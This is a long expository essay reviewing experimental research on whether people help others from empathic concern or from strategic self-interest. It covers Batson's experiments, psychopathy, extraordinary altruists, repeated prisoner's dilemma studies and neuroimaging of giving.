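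Critics pointed out that leaving the room ends a person's distress only if she then stops thinking about Elaine. Someone who left her own mother in that state would go on feeling terrible, and the students who felt the most concern may have expected something similar. They would then have had a selfish reason to help even when they were free to leave. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this explanation in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could put the person in need out of their minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, empathic concern was still associated with helping when participants thought forgetting the person would be fairly easy.

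### Shame, guilt, sadness and merging

People who feel concern might also help because they fear others will think badly of them if they refuse. Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this in 1986 with notes from a lonely first-year student, Janet Arnold, who hoped to find a friend. They asked some participants to imagine how Janet felt and others to read the notes objectively. They invited everyone to spend time with her. In the private version, replies went into sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn that anyone had been asked. In the public version, both Janet and the experimenter would know who had refused. Participants who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time in both versions, so fear of disapproval does not explain the extra help.

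A sealed envelope doesn't protect someone who refuses from guilt, however, because she still knows what she has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that many people believe in a god who sees everything and punishes those who neglect the needy, and that Batson's experiments did not rule out fear of this punishment as a motive. To test for guilt, Batson and colleagues (1988) gave some participants a good excuse by telling them that most of the people asked before them had refused. Participants who felt little concern helped less when they had the excuse, but those who felt more concern kept helping. This is evidence that guilt isn't the whole explanation, though an excuse that satisfies an indifferent person may not ease the conscience of someone who is already moved.

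The social psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed that people help to relieve their own sadness. According to his negative-state relief model, seeing someone suffer makes people sad, and they have learned since childhood that helping cheers them up. Making it easy to leave would not remove this motive, because people can walk away and still be sad. But anything else that lifted their mood should make them less helpful. In 1987 Cialdini and colleagues gave participants a dummy pill and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so that helping could not improve it. Empathic participants who believed this were no more helpful than the rest, as the model predicts.

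David Schroeder, John Dovidio and colleagues (1988) did not get the same result. They also gave participants a drug that supposedly froze their mood, but the empathic ones mostly went on helping. Batson's team told people they were about to watch a film that would cheer them up whether or not they helped. Those who felt little concern then helped less, but those who felt more did not. Cialdini's explanation may well apply to some helpers but not others.

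If people help for the pleasure of having been the one who helped, they should be disappointed when someone else helps first. In another of the 1988 experiments, participants who felt concern were just as pleased to learn that the person's trouble had ended without their help. Mark Sibicky and colleagues set up a task in which help would benefit the other person in the short term but, for half of the participants, might harm that person later. Batson reports that people who felt concern helped less when there was a risk of harm. Someone who wanted only the good feeling of helping would have had little reason to help less.

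Cialdini's last alternative was that people help because they feel at one with the person in need. In three studies published in 1997, he and his colleagues asked people how close they felt to someone in need, using pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and how far they would use the word "we" for the two of them. They concluded that this sense of oneness led people to help and that empathic concern had no effect of its own. If helpers confuse themselves with the person they help, their kindness is a form of self-interest.

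Overlapping circles are poor evidence of such confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being similar to someone from being the same person. When Sophia saves for her old age at thirty, she is acting in her own interest, because she and the seventy-year-old who will spend the money are one person. Someone who chooses the circles with the most overlap does not believe that she and her friend are one person in that sense, and she would be deluded if she did. Batson and colleagues also identified faults in the methods of the 1997 studies, and when they ran two experiments without those faults, empathic concern did lead to helping.

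A later experiment by Batson's team makes merging even less plausible. They asked women students to read about Kayla, who was recovering from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a fellow student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most like themselves but felt the least concern for her. Their concern averaged 4.25 on a seven-point scale for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Batson takes this as a sign that concern for strangers grew out of parental care. The result also complicates his experiment with Elaine, which used similarity to raise concern. Similarity may have worked there by making the students value Elaine more.

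### What the experiments leave open

Most of these experiments used a few dozen students, and many psychological findings from that period have failed to replicate in larger samples. But the basic link between concern and helping has held up. William McAuliffe and colleagues found strong support for it in a 2018 online study of 680 people, with hypotheses registered in advance.

The usual method of raising concern, asking people to imagine a sufferer's feelings, has worked less well. In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (2020), McAuliffe and colleagues combined many experiments that had asked people either to do this or to stay objective. Compared with people given no instructions, those asked to stay objective felt less concern, but those asked to imagine the feelings did not feel significantly more. The "high-empathy" groups in many studies may therefore have been reacting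 normally, while the others were holding back their sympathy. This does not undermine the comparison between the groups, and it suggests that people often feel concern for a stranger without prompting.

Showing that concern leads to helping is easier than showing why. Batson eliminates selfish explanations one at a time, and he accepts that he can never be sure he has thought of them all. Some of the remaining explanations are not selfish, but do not involve wanting the other person's good for its own sake. People may help to uphold a principle such as fairness, to follow a norm of their culture, or because past rewards have made helping a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Batson designed none of his experiments to exclude these explanations.

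Even so, this work is evidence against hedonism. Hedonism has to explain all kind behaviour, and its most natural explanation, that people help to relieve their own distress, repeatedly predicted the wrong experimental result. Its defenders can keep suggesting subtler pleasures and pains, but they have little evidence that these motivate people. It seems more likely than not that people sometimes want a stranger's suffering to end and are not thinking of themselves. They may have acquired this desire because kindness once brought them rewards. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz would still call it altruistic, though of a less pure kind, because the person now wants the other's good.

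### Psychopathy as a test case

If concern for others matters, people who lack it should behave differently even when they understand others well. Psychopathy comes close to this combination. The term describes a personality marked by callousness, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. In 1996, James Blair and colleagues found that imprisoned psychopaths did about as well as other prisoners on an advanced test of theory of mind. In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (2018), however, Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers found that prisoners with strong psychopathic traits took less account of another person's viewpoint when the task did not require it, though they could adopt it when asked.

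Understanding others and feeling for them also seem to contribute separately to generosity in ordinary people. Anita Tusche and colleagues scanned people as they decided how much to give to various charities. Era, Fusaro and Gallo (2017) report in *Decoding the Charitable Brain* that one brain region supported donations prompted by empathy and another supported those prompted by working out what others think. They add that the two processes may share a control region at the front of the brain and so may not be fully independent. People can also use their understanding of others against them. Batson observes that a skilled negotiator or chess player imagines an opponent's thoughts in order to defeat him.

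In economic games, psychopathic people are generally less kind. Andreas Mokros and colleagues (2008) found that psychopathic offenders defected more often than a comparison group in a prisoner's dilemma, and earned more by doing so. Michael Koenigs, Michael Kruepke and Joseph Newman (2010) found that psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety, whom some researchers regard as the core type, gave away less in the dictator game. Xu Gong and colleagues (2019) found that psychopathic traits were related to weaker guilt aversion and less trustworthiness in social decisions.

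Matthew Gervais and colleagues studied milder psychopathic traits in students in *The strategy of psychopathy* (2013). Groups of strangers talked, then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each other without warning. Callous and manipulative students defected selectively. They were more likely to defect if a partner had interrupted them a lot, or if they had found no sign that the two would meet again. They seem to have reserved their cooperation for people who might be useful later.

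These results suggest that strategic understanding is enough to produce kind behaviour only when the other person can repay it. A dictator who understands the game knows that giving will bring her nothing, so she has no reason to give without concern, guilt or some other motive.

Psychopathic people are often impulsive, though, rather than purely strategic. Many of those in these studies were in prison, which a careful egoist would try to avoid. In Koenigs's experiment, the prisoners who gave little as dictators also turned down more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, losing money that a calculating player would have taken. Some of their unkindness may come from anger or poor planning, and a selfish person with more self-control would probably behave well more often.

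### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Some people donate a kidney to a stranger, accepting surgery, pain and some medical risk for someone who may never learn their names. Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 such donors and 20 other people for *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014). On average, the donors had a larger right amygdala, and it reacted more strongly to frightened faces. The amygdala helps people recognise fear in others. Earlier studies had found that it was smaller and reacted less to frightened faces in people with psychopathic traits.

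Shawn Rhoads, Marsh and colleagues widened the comparison in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists* (2023). They tested kidney, liver and bone-marrow donors, people who had carried out heroic rescues, and aid workers. Most people will give up less money to benefit someone who is more distant from them, but the altruists' generosity fell off less steeply. The altruists also reported less personal distress than other people when they saw someone suffer. If they had acted to relieve their own distress, we would expect them to feel more of it. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the researchers tested people after their good deeds. Hospitals also screen living donors psychologically before operating, so the donors' calm may partly reflect the screening.

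Effective altruists, like kidney donors, make large sacrifices for strangers. They try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money, and some of their leading thinkers regard empathy as a poor guide because it favours people who are nearby or easy to picture. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the general public. On average, the effective altruists reported giving away 15.6% of their income, the organ donors 10.5% and the public 3.7%. Both groups of altruists also volunteered more than twice as much of their time as the public did.

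The organ donors stood out for empathy and the effective altruists for reasoning ability. Across the study, empathy and reasoning ability separately predicted a greater willingness to help distant people and to choose the help that does most good, and people who had both were often the most willing. Law and colleagues measured these abilities without changing them, so their results can't show that either one causes generosity. Like the father comparing insurance policies, the effective altruists are working out benefits to other people, so their reasoning is not explicit strategic reasoning.

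## What explicit strategic reasoning takes, and how much of it people do

Someone who cooperates only because it benefits them has to work out that it does. Suppose Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and neither knows how many rounds there will be. In each round, they get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing.

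To choose by calculation, Ann needs to know Ben's payoffs as well as her own, or she cannot tell what might tempt him. She has to estimate how likely they are to play again and predict how he will respond to each thing she might do. Then she has to compare what she would earn over time by cooperating and by defecting, giving less weight to rounds that may never happen. If Ann likes Ben, or cooperates out of habit, she can skip all of this.

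### When cooperation pays

Suppose the game has a fixed probability δ (delta) of continuing after each round. Ben follows a rule game theorists call the grim trigger, which means he cooperates until Ann defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game. This is the harshest retaliation open to him, so if it does not give Ann a selfish reason to cooperate, nothing else he does will.

If Ann always cooperates, she can expect to earn

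3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If she defects in the first round, she earns $5 at once. Ben will never cooperate again, so she should keep defecting and take $1 a round instead of nothing:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least one half. Defecting gains Ann $2 now and costs her $2 in every later round, so she breaks even when δ is one half, because she can then expect one later round on average. The chance of continuing never changes, so the same comparison applies in every round.

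This assumes that Ann knows Ben's rule. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) allow for her doubts in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* by supposing that he either follows the grim trigger or always defects. If δ is 0.75, cooperating earns her $4 more than defecting when Ben follows the grim trigger. When he always defects, it earns her $1 less, because she gets nothing in the first round and then starts defecting too. She should therefore cooperate if she thinks there is at least a 20% chance that he follows the grim trigger.

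| Chance of another round | Ann cooperates, Ben uses the grim trigger | Ann defects, Ben uses the grim trigger | How likely the grim trigger must be for cooperation to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $4.00 | $5.33 | Never pays |
| 50% | $6.00 | $6.00 | 100% |
| 60% | $7.50 | $6.50 | 50% |
| 75% | $12.00 | $8.00 | 20% |
| 90% | $30.00 | $14.00 | 6% |

### How people respond to the chance of another round

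Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the choices of 2,415 people from 15 papers. In most of these experiments, participants played a series of repeated games, changed partners between games, and knew the probability that each game would continue after any round. The table below gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round, separating games in which two selfish players could sustain cooperation from games in which another round was too unlikely, given the payoffs, for them to do so.

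| | Cooperation could not pay | Cooperation could pay |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 34% | 51% |
| Seventh game | 14% | 49% |
| Fifteenth game | 17% | 53% |

People respond to the incentive, and more strongly with practice. Most of the change comes from people who stop cooperating when it cannot earn them more. Even after fourteen games, nearly half of the participants defected in the first round when cooperation could have earned them more.

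Doubts about the other player explain some of these defections. By the fifteenth game, 63% of players cooperated when doing so was worthwhile for someone who gave their partner an even chance of using the grim trigger, and 20% did when it wasn't. Cooperation became very common only when it was worthwhile even for players with little confidence in their partners. People also seem to be good at predicting what their partners will do. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do and found that their answers were generally accurate.

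Early experiments may have found that the chance of another round had little effect on cooperation because people had too little practice. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play just one repeated game for each set of conditions. Raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% increased cooperation in the first round from 19% to 36%. For the same payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that such a change would raise cooperation by 13 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. Earlier, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Pedro Dal Bó let people play several games and found that cooperation was four times as common with a 75% chance of another round as in games with only one round. He also reports that the effect closely followed what the theory predicts.

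### A known last round

When both players know which round is the last, the theory predicts that two selfish players will defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten of ten, so both will defect in it. Cooperating in round nine then cannot earn any reward in round ten, so they will defect in round nine as well, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, requires each player to follow the argument and to trust that the other has followed it too.

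People learn part of this lesson. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants. In most versions of the game, cooperation in the last round was close to zero or soon fell to a low level. They then ran a new experiment in which students played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation more or less attractive.

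In the eight-round game with the more attractive payoffs, cooperation in the first round rose with practice to nearly 90%, while cooperation in the last round fell. In the students' first few games, cooperation lasted about six rounds. By the end of the session, it began to collapse after four or five. Students were learning to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect, and they gradually started defecting earlier. This is sensible, because the best reply to someone who will defect in round five is to defect in round four. But after thirty games, cooperation still had not collapsed in the first round.

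People seem to cooperate more in longer games largely because they can gain more by cooperating. Researchers have often supposed instead that people cannot reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by comparing an eight-round game with a four-round game that had more attractive payoffs, chosen so that a player needed the same confidence in the other to make opening with cooperation worthwhile. If the number of reasoning steps mattered, students should have cooperated more in the longer game, but they opened with cooperation about equally often in both, mostly between 40% and 60% of the time.

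The drop in cooperation in the last round could mean that people had been cooperating strategically, but someone who likes to return kindness may also defect at the end because she expects her partner to. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens separated these motives by asking players to choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Some players could also make their choice depend on what their partner did. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that people cooperated more when the game might continue, and that few cooperated in a last round even if their partner had done so. A player who wanted to return kindness would have cooperated then, so this is good evidence that much of the earlier cooperation was meant to influence the partner's future behaviour.

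### Whether generous people cooperate more

If people cooperated in repeated games mainly out of concern for others, those who give money to strangers should cooperate more. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, tested this with 278 people, mostly undergraduates in the Boston area. Cooperating cost a player two units and gave the partner three, four, five or eight, depending on the session. After each round, the game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing. To imitate everyday misunderstandings, the computer reversed one choice in eight, and players were not told when it had reversed their partner's.

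Selfish players could sustain some cooperation in every version except the one where the partner gained only three units. After these games, each participant divided $6 with a stranger who would take part in a later study. Forty-five percent gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

In the version where cooperation could not be profitable, participants who gave money cooperated more than those who gave none (p = 0.045). In the other versions, giving did not predict cooperation. People who kept the whole $6 were slightly less likely to always defect, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.059). Selfish participants seem to have noticed when cooperation was profitable.

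Participants also rated their reasons for cooperating. Across all versions, a large majority rated earning the most points in the long run above helping the other player, doing the right thing or avoiding upsetting someone. People may misreport their motives, but these answers fit how they played.

The link between generosity and cooperation rests on only 72 people in three sessions, and it was weaker when Dreber and colleagues used the size of the gift instead of whether people gave at all. The result still makes sense, because the version where cooperation was unprofitable was the only one in which a selfish player had reason to act differently from a generous one. Even there, 54% of opening moves in the last few games were cooperative, compared with 75% to 79% in the other versions, so profit explains the increase but not all of the cooperation.

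### Where reasoning runs out

A guessing game shows the limits of people's strategic reasoning. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in 1995, the average first guess was about 37, many guesses fell near 33 or 22, and very few people chose zero.

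Most players therefore seem to reason only one or two steps ahead. But someone who sees that the argument leads to zero can still have good reason to choose 22 if she doubts that the others have seen it.

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed this excuse by replacing Ben with a computer. They told participants that it followed the grim trigger and explained exactly what that meant. The payoffs gave participants the same threshold as Ann's, so they earned most on average by always cooperating when the chance of another round was above one half, and by always defecting when it was below. Participants didn't have to guess their opponent's intentions, and they had no reason to feel sorry for a computer.

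In each of the three groups, two of students and one of online workers, only 1% to 3% of participants played this way throughout. Participants' opening moves were more sensible. In one group of students, 10% opened by cooperating when the chance of another round was 10%, and 76% when it was 70%. Among the online workers, 26% and 74% did. But 40% to 54% of each group cooperated at least once after defecting. This could only lose them money, because once they had defected, the computer would defect for the rest of the game whatever they did.

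Many players also began by cooperating, then defected when they guessed that the game was about to end. They had no way to know this, because the chance of another round was always the same. Duffy and colleagues found that these guesses became more common with practice, so experience does not always bring people closer to the best strategy.

Participants who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers earned more and made fewer of the pointless moves. More patient people were more likely to open by cooperating, but only among low scorers. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who don't understand the problem well fall back on what usually works for them outside the laboratory. This may be why some people cooperated with a computer at a 10% chance of another round, a choice that looks generous although no other person could benefit from it.

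Intelligence also seems to help people cooperate. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos divided participants into two groups by their scores on an intelligence test, and each group played repeated prisoner's dilemmas among themselves. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, who describe an early version of the study, the groups behaved alike in the first game when the chance of another round was high, but the higher-scoring group then learned to cooperate. This difference did not appear when the chance of another round was lower. The higher-scoring participants seem to have been better at seeing when cooperation was worth the risk, and their partners could see it too. If they had simply been kinder, they should have cooperated more in both conditions.

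Duffy and colleagues say that the version of this study published in 2019 also found that players with higher ability made fewer mistakes and earned more, but they question how it identified mistakes. Proto and colleagues counted defecting right after both players had cooperated as a mistake, but the experiment with the computer suggests that some people do this deliberately, betting that the game is about to end.

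### What players look at

A player who never looks at the other person's payoffs can only predict what that person will do by guessing from past experience. Researchers can check where players look by recording their eye movements. *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation* (Lugrin, Konovalov and Ruff, 2025) cites earlier work in which people who played closer to the theoretical prediction looked longer at both players' payoffs. The others looked only at their own, which suggests that some people skip the first step of strategic reasoning.

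Looking at another person's payoffs can also be a sign of caring about that person. Lugrin and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 88 people as each played 192 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Participants learned nothing about their partner's choices until the end, so they could not influence the partner's later moves. They cooperated 23% of the time. In 72% of the trials they looked first at one of their own payoffs, and those who spent more time looking at the other person's payoffs cooperated more.

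This correlation does not show whether attention affects kindness or the reverse, so the experimenters varied where the options appeared on the screen without changing what anyone could earn. Participants cooperated in 25% of trials when the partner's cooperative option was in the bottom row and in 22% when it was in the top row. The partners, who made the same decisions in a brain scanner, showed a similar effect. The position of the options should not affect someone who calculates carefully or someone with a settled concern for the other player.

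The effect is small, and it is unclear how attention produces it. People spent more time looking at the cooperative row when it was at the top, yet they cooperated less. Lugrin and colleagues think the order in which people looked at the payoffs mattered more than the total time. They had not preregistered any hypotheses, so other researchers need to test this explanation. The model they fitted to the choices suggests that the layout changed how much people expected the other player to cooperate, but not how much they cared about that player.

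### Getting the answer without calculating

A person can respond to incentives correctly without having worked anything out. Suppose Ann plays many games against people who use the grim trigger, and tries cooperating in some and defecting in others. When the chance of another round is 75%, she averages $12 per game if she cooperates and $8 if she defects. When the chance is 25%, she averages $4 if she cooperates and $5.33 if she defects. If she repeats whatever has paid better, she will end up cooperating when the chance is 75% and defecting when it is 25%. Her behavior would then match the theory's prediction, though she may never have thought about the continuation probability.

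People do learn partly in this way. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where selfish players could not sustain cooperation, it fell to low levels as people gained experience. Someone who had worked this out at the start would not have needed the experience. In their review, people were also 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. Someone reasoning strategically might do this too, since meeting one cooperative partner is a reason to expect others.

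The effect of the previous game's length is harder to explain by calculation. Participants were about six percentage points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after a game of five. But they knew the chance of another round, so the length of one game gave them no information about the length of the next. Few can have badly misunderstood the odds. When Dal Bó asked people how many rounds to expect, 71% were exactly right for a continuation probability of one half, and 56% for three-quarters. Participants may have cooperated more after long games because cooperation had recently paid well.

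The strategies people use do not require much thought either. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat accounted for most of the play in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions that Dal Bó and Fréchette examined. The two economists use these strategies to describe the pattern of choices, and do not claim that people form them in their heads and then carry them out. Other researchers have gone further and built learning models that forecast cooperation from the rewards of past choices.

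Trial and error within the experiment cannot explain everything. Even in their first game, before they had any results to learn from, people cooperated more when cooperation could be profitable (51%, compared with 34% when it could not). They may have brought that response from ordinary life, where people generally treat a neighbour more carefully than a stranger on a train. But Reuben and Suetens's players chose differently depending on whether a round was the last, which suggests they were looking at least one step ahead. Most plausibly, people look a short way ahead, rely on habit for the rest, and correct themselves when the results are poor.

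### Giving under threat

People can have a strategic reason to be kind even to someone they will never meet again. In the ultimatum game, a proposer only has to foresee that the recipient may refuse the offer. A 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen found that proposers offered about 40% of the money on average. In Christoph Engel's 2011 review of the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse, people gave about 28%.

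The difference of 12 percentage points is only a rough measure of how much people add to their offers to avoid refusal, because the two reviews cover different people and procedures. Adding money can be entirely selfish. If half of all recipients would refuse $2 out of $10 and none would refuse $5, a proposer earns $4 on average by offering $2 and $5 by offering $5.

Nikolaus Steinbeis, Boris Bernhardt and Tania Singer used the same comparison in 2012 to study how this kind of strategy develops. They had schoolchildren play both games and measured how much more each child offered when the other child could refuse. Older children raised their offers more, and differences in how much children cared about others did not explain the change. Steinbeis and colleagues linked it to impulse control and to the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that matures late.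 Younger children knew what a fair offer was but found it harder to resist keeping the money. Acting strategically therefore takes enough self-control to give something up now, as well as an understanding of what the other child may do.

Christian Ruff, Giuseppe Ugazio and Ernst Fehr (2013) tried to alter this kind of behaviour. Participants decided how much money to transfer to another person. In some rounds the recipient could punish them for giving too little, and in others the recipient could not. Meanwhile, the experimenters passed a weak electric current through the scalp to make the right lateral prefrontal cortex more or less excitable. When they made it more excitable, people gave more under the threat of punishment but less when they were free to choose. When they made it less excitable, the opposite happened.

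If people gave voluntarily only because they treated every situation as one where they might be punished, the current should have moved both kinds of giving in the same direction. It did not, which suggests that the two depend on at least partly different processes. Because the current spreads beyond its target, the result is weaker evidence about which part of the brain is responsible. The current did not change what people thought was fair or how much punishment they expected for giving too little, but it did change how they acted on those beliefs.

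## Brain scans and time pressure as tests of feeling against calculation

Someone who gives $3 to a stranger may not know why she did it, and an experimenter who sees only the gift can't tell either. Researchers have therefore tried to study the decision as it happens. Some scan people's brains, and others make people decide quickly, on the theory that kind impulses arise faster than calculations.

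### Scans of altruistic and strategic giving

Many brain-scanning experiments on giving have only 20 or 30 participants, and their results often conflict. For example, two teams each compared giving in the dictator game with giving in the ultimatum game, but the brain regions they identified did not overlap. *A comparative fMRI meta-analysis of altruistic and strategic decisions to give* (Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn, 2019) combined 36 studies, with 1,150 participants in total, to look for a more reliable pattern.

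The studies were sorted by task into two groups. In the altruistic group, giving could not bring the giver any outside reward. These tasks were dictator games, donations to charity, and choices in which people could give up money to make another person's electric shocks less painful. In the strategic group, giving might bring a reward. These tasks were ultimatum games, trust games, public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas.

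The labels "strategic" and "altruistic" describe the situation rather than the giver's motive. A proposer in the ultimatum game who offers half because she thinks it fair counts as a strategic giver, and a dictator who wants to impress the experimenter counts as an altruistic one. Prisoner's dilemmas count as strategic, although a player who plays only once cannot earn more by cooperating. The comparison can therefore show how the brain responds when giving may pay, but it cannot show that anyone was calculating.

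In both groups, several regions that respond to rewards were more active when people gave than when they chose selfishly. One was in the striatum, where Moll and Harbaugh had found responses to charitable gifts. Another was the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain that tracks how much people value their options.

Parts of the striatum were more active during strategic giving, and the subgenual cingulate cortex was more active during altruistic giving. The subgenual cingulate cortex had also responded strongly to donations in Moll's study. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn suggest that the prospect of money may add to the satisfaction of giving, or may affect the striatum more than that satisfaction does.

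The differences between strategic and altruistic giving come from very small patches of brain. Researchers divide a scan into tiny cubes called voxels. The cluster centred on the left striatum contained 1,798 voxels when altruistic giving was compared with selfish choices. The two striatal clusters more active in strategic than in altruistic giving contained only 13 and 10 voxels, and the subgenual cluster more active in altruistic giving contained 15. Adding a few more studies could easily make clusters that small disappear.

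More than half of the suitable studies were also missing from the analysis. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn identified 35 altruistic studies and 45 strategic ones, and asked the researchers who ran them for complete maps of brain activity. They obtained usable maps from 18 of the altruistic studies and 10 of the strategic ones. For eight others, they had only the coordinates of the most active points. A single experiment with 164 people supplied over a quarter of the participants in the strategic group.

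Altruistic and strategic giving also produced different patterns of activity within the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (p = 0.005). Activity during altruistic giving was greatest towards the back of this region, while activity during strategic giving increased towards the front. Earlier reviews had found that basic rewards such as food tend to activate the back of the region and money the front. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn therefore suggest that warm glow may resemble basic rewards. They add that the two kinds of giving also differ in how soon and how surely the reward comes, which might produce the same pattern.

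### Inferring a feeling from an active region

These results may not show that giving feels good, although Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn write that both kinds of giving are "consistently rewarding to the giver". The argument is that people enjoyed giving, since the regions active when they gave are also active when people enjoy something. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and it is unreliable if those regions are also active for other reasons.

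Suppose participants felt pleasure in 100 of 200 experiments. A certain brain region was active in 80 of those 100 and in 60 of the others. If we know only that the region was active in an experiment, the chance that its participants felt pleasure is 80 out of 140, or 57%. The chance was 50% before we knew about the activity, so we have learned very little, even though the region usually responds to pleasure. If the region had been active in only 5 of the other experiments, the chance would be 80 out of 85, or 94%.

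According to a review cited by Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn, activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, makes it moderately likely that some reward process is under way. But Berridge's experiments on rats showed that a reward process need not involve pleasure. Activity in the amygdala, which was greater when people gave strategically than when they were selfish, is even harder to interpret because researchers have linked the amygdala to reward, fear, aggression and the dislike of losing money.

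The results also depend on what researchers compare giving with. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active when people gave than when they were selfish, but less active than when they were resting. Its activity may therefore have fallen less when people gave than when they kept the money. Another region, near the right ear, helps people work out what others intend. It was more active in strategic than in altruistic giving when Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn used all the studies, but more active in altruistic giving when they used only studies that compared giving with selfish choices. Either result alone could have supported a convincing explanation of which givers think harder about other people.

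### Known motives and damaged brains

Grit Hein and colleagues avoided some of this guesswork by creating the motives in the experiment. In *The brain's functional network architecture reveals human motives* (2016), participants watched one partner receive painful shocks, which tends to arouse empathy. A different partner gave up money to save the participant from shocks, so the participant had a favour to return. Participants then divided money between themselves and these partners while in a scanner.

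Hein's team could not tell which motive people had from the amount of activity in the brain regions it examined. But the researchers could predict the motive with high accuracy from estimates of how activity in each region influenced activity in the others. When people acted from empathy, the main feature was the influence of the anterior cingulate cortex on the anterior insula, two regions that respond to other people's pain. When they returned a favour, the insula also had a strong influence on the striatum.

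This is better evidence about motives than a list of active brain regions, because the experimenters had reason to know what the motives were. It does not separate feeling from calculation, though, since people can return a favour out of gratitude or a sense of obligation. The method also relies on scans of people whose motives are already known, so researchers cannot yet use it to find out why someone returned a lost wallet. A behavioural result that is easier to apply to everyday life is that mostly selfish people became more generous after watching someone in pain, but not after someone had done them a favour.

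Scans show which regions are active when people help, but not whether people need those regions to help. Studies of patients with brain damage can help show whether they do. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), Patricia Lockwood, Jo Cutler and colleagues tested 25 patients with damage to that region, 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Participants chose between resting and making a physical effort to earn rewards, either for themselves or for another person. The patients with ventromedial damage were less willing than either comparison group to work for the other person, and they used less force when they did.

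Damage near the middle of the region made patients less helpful than those with damage elsewhere, while damage further to the side made them more helpful. These results suggest that the region contributes to the motivation to help, which a scan alone could not establish. But the experiment measured effort, and a person may lose the drive to help others while still feeling sorry for them.

### Deciding in ten seconds

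Research on time pressure draws on dual-process theories, in which people have a fast, effortless way of deciding and a slow, controlled one. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak applied this idea to kindness in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). In one experiment, people played a one-shot public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 40 cents to keep or contribute, and every cent contributed returned half a cent to each of the four. The experimenters told some players to decide within ten seconds and others to think for at least ten seconds. Those who decided quickly contributed more.

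Rand and colleagues later explained this result with the social heuristics hypothesis. In daily life, people usually deal with the same neighbours and co-workers repeatedly, and those who cheat get a bad reputation, so people usually benefit from cooperating. According to the hypothesis, behaviour that usually benefits people becomes automatic, and they carry it into situations where it doesn't benefit them, such as an anonymous game with strangers. If they have time to think, they notice that this situation is different and keep more of the money.

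Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, tested three further predictions with 963 Americans online. People who cannot trust those around them would presumably never have formed a habit of cooperating, and people who have played many of these games would have lost it, so time pressure should increase contributions mainly among trusting newcomers. It should also make no difference when contributing is the most profitable choice, because thinking it over then gives people no selfish reason to hold back. To test this last prediction, the experimenters multiplied some groups' contributions by six instead of two, so contributors got back 1.5 cents for each cent they put in.

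When contributing was costly, time pressure made no detectable difference overall, but trusting newcomers contributed 11.7 cents more when they had to hurry (p = 0.023). Only 15% of participants were newcomers, so this result comes from a few dozen people at most. When contributing was profitable, time pressure made no difference, as predicted. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because time pressure made no difference for most people when contributing was costly either. Many players also misunderstood the game. Even when contributing everything would have earned them the most, 41% didn't realise this.

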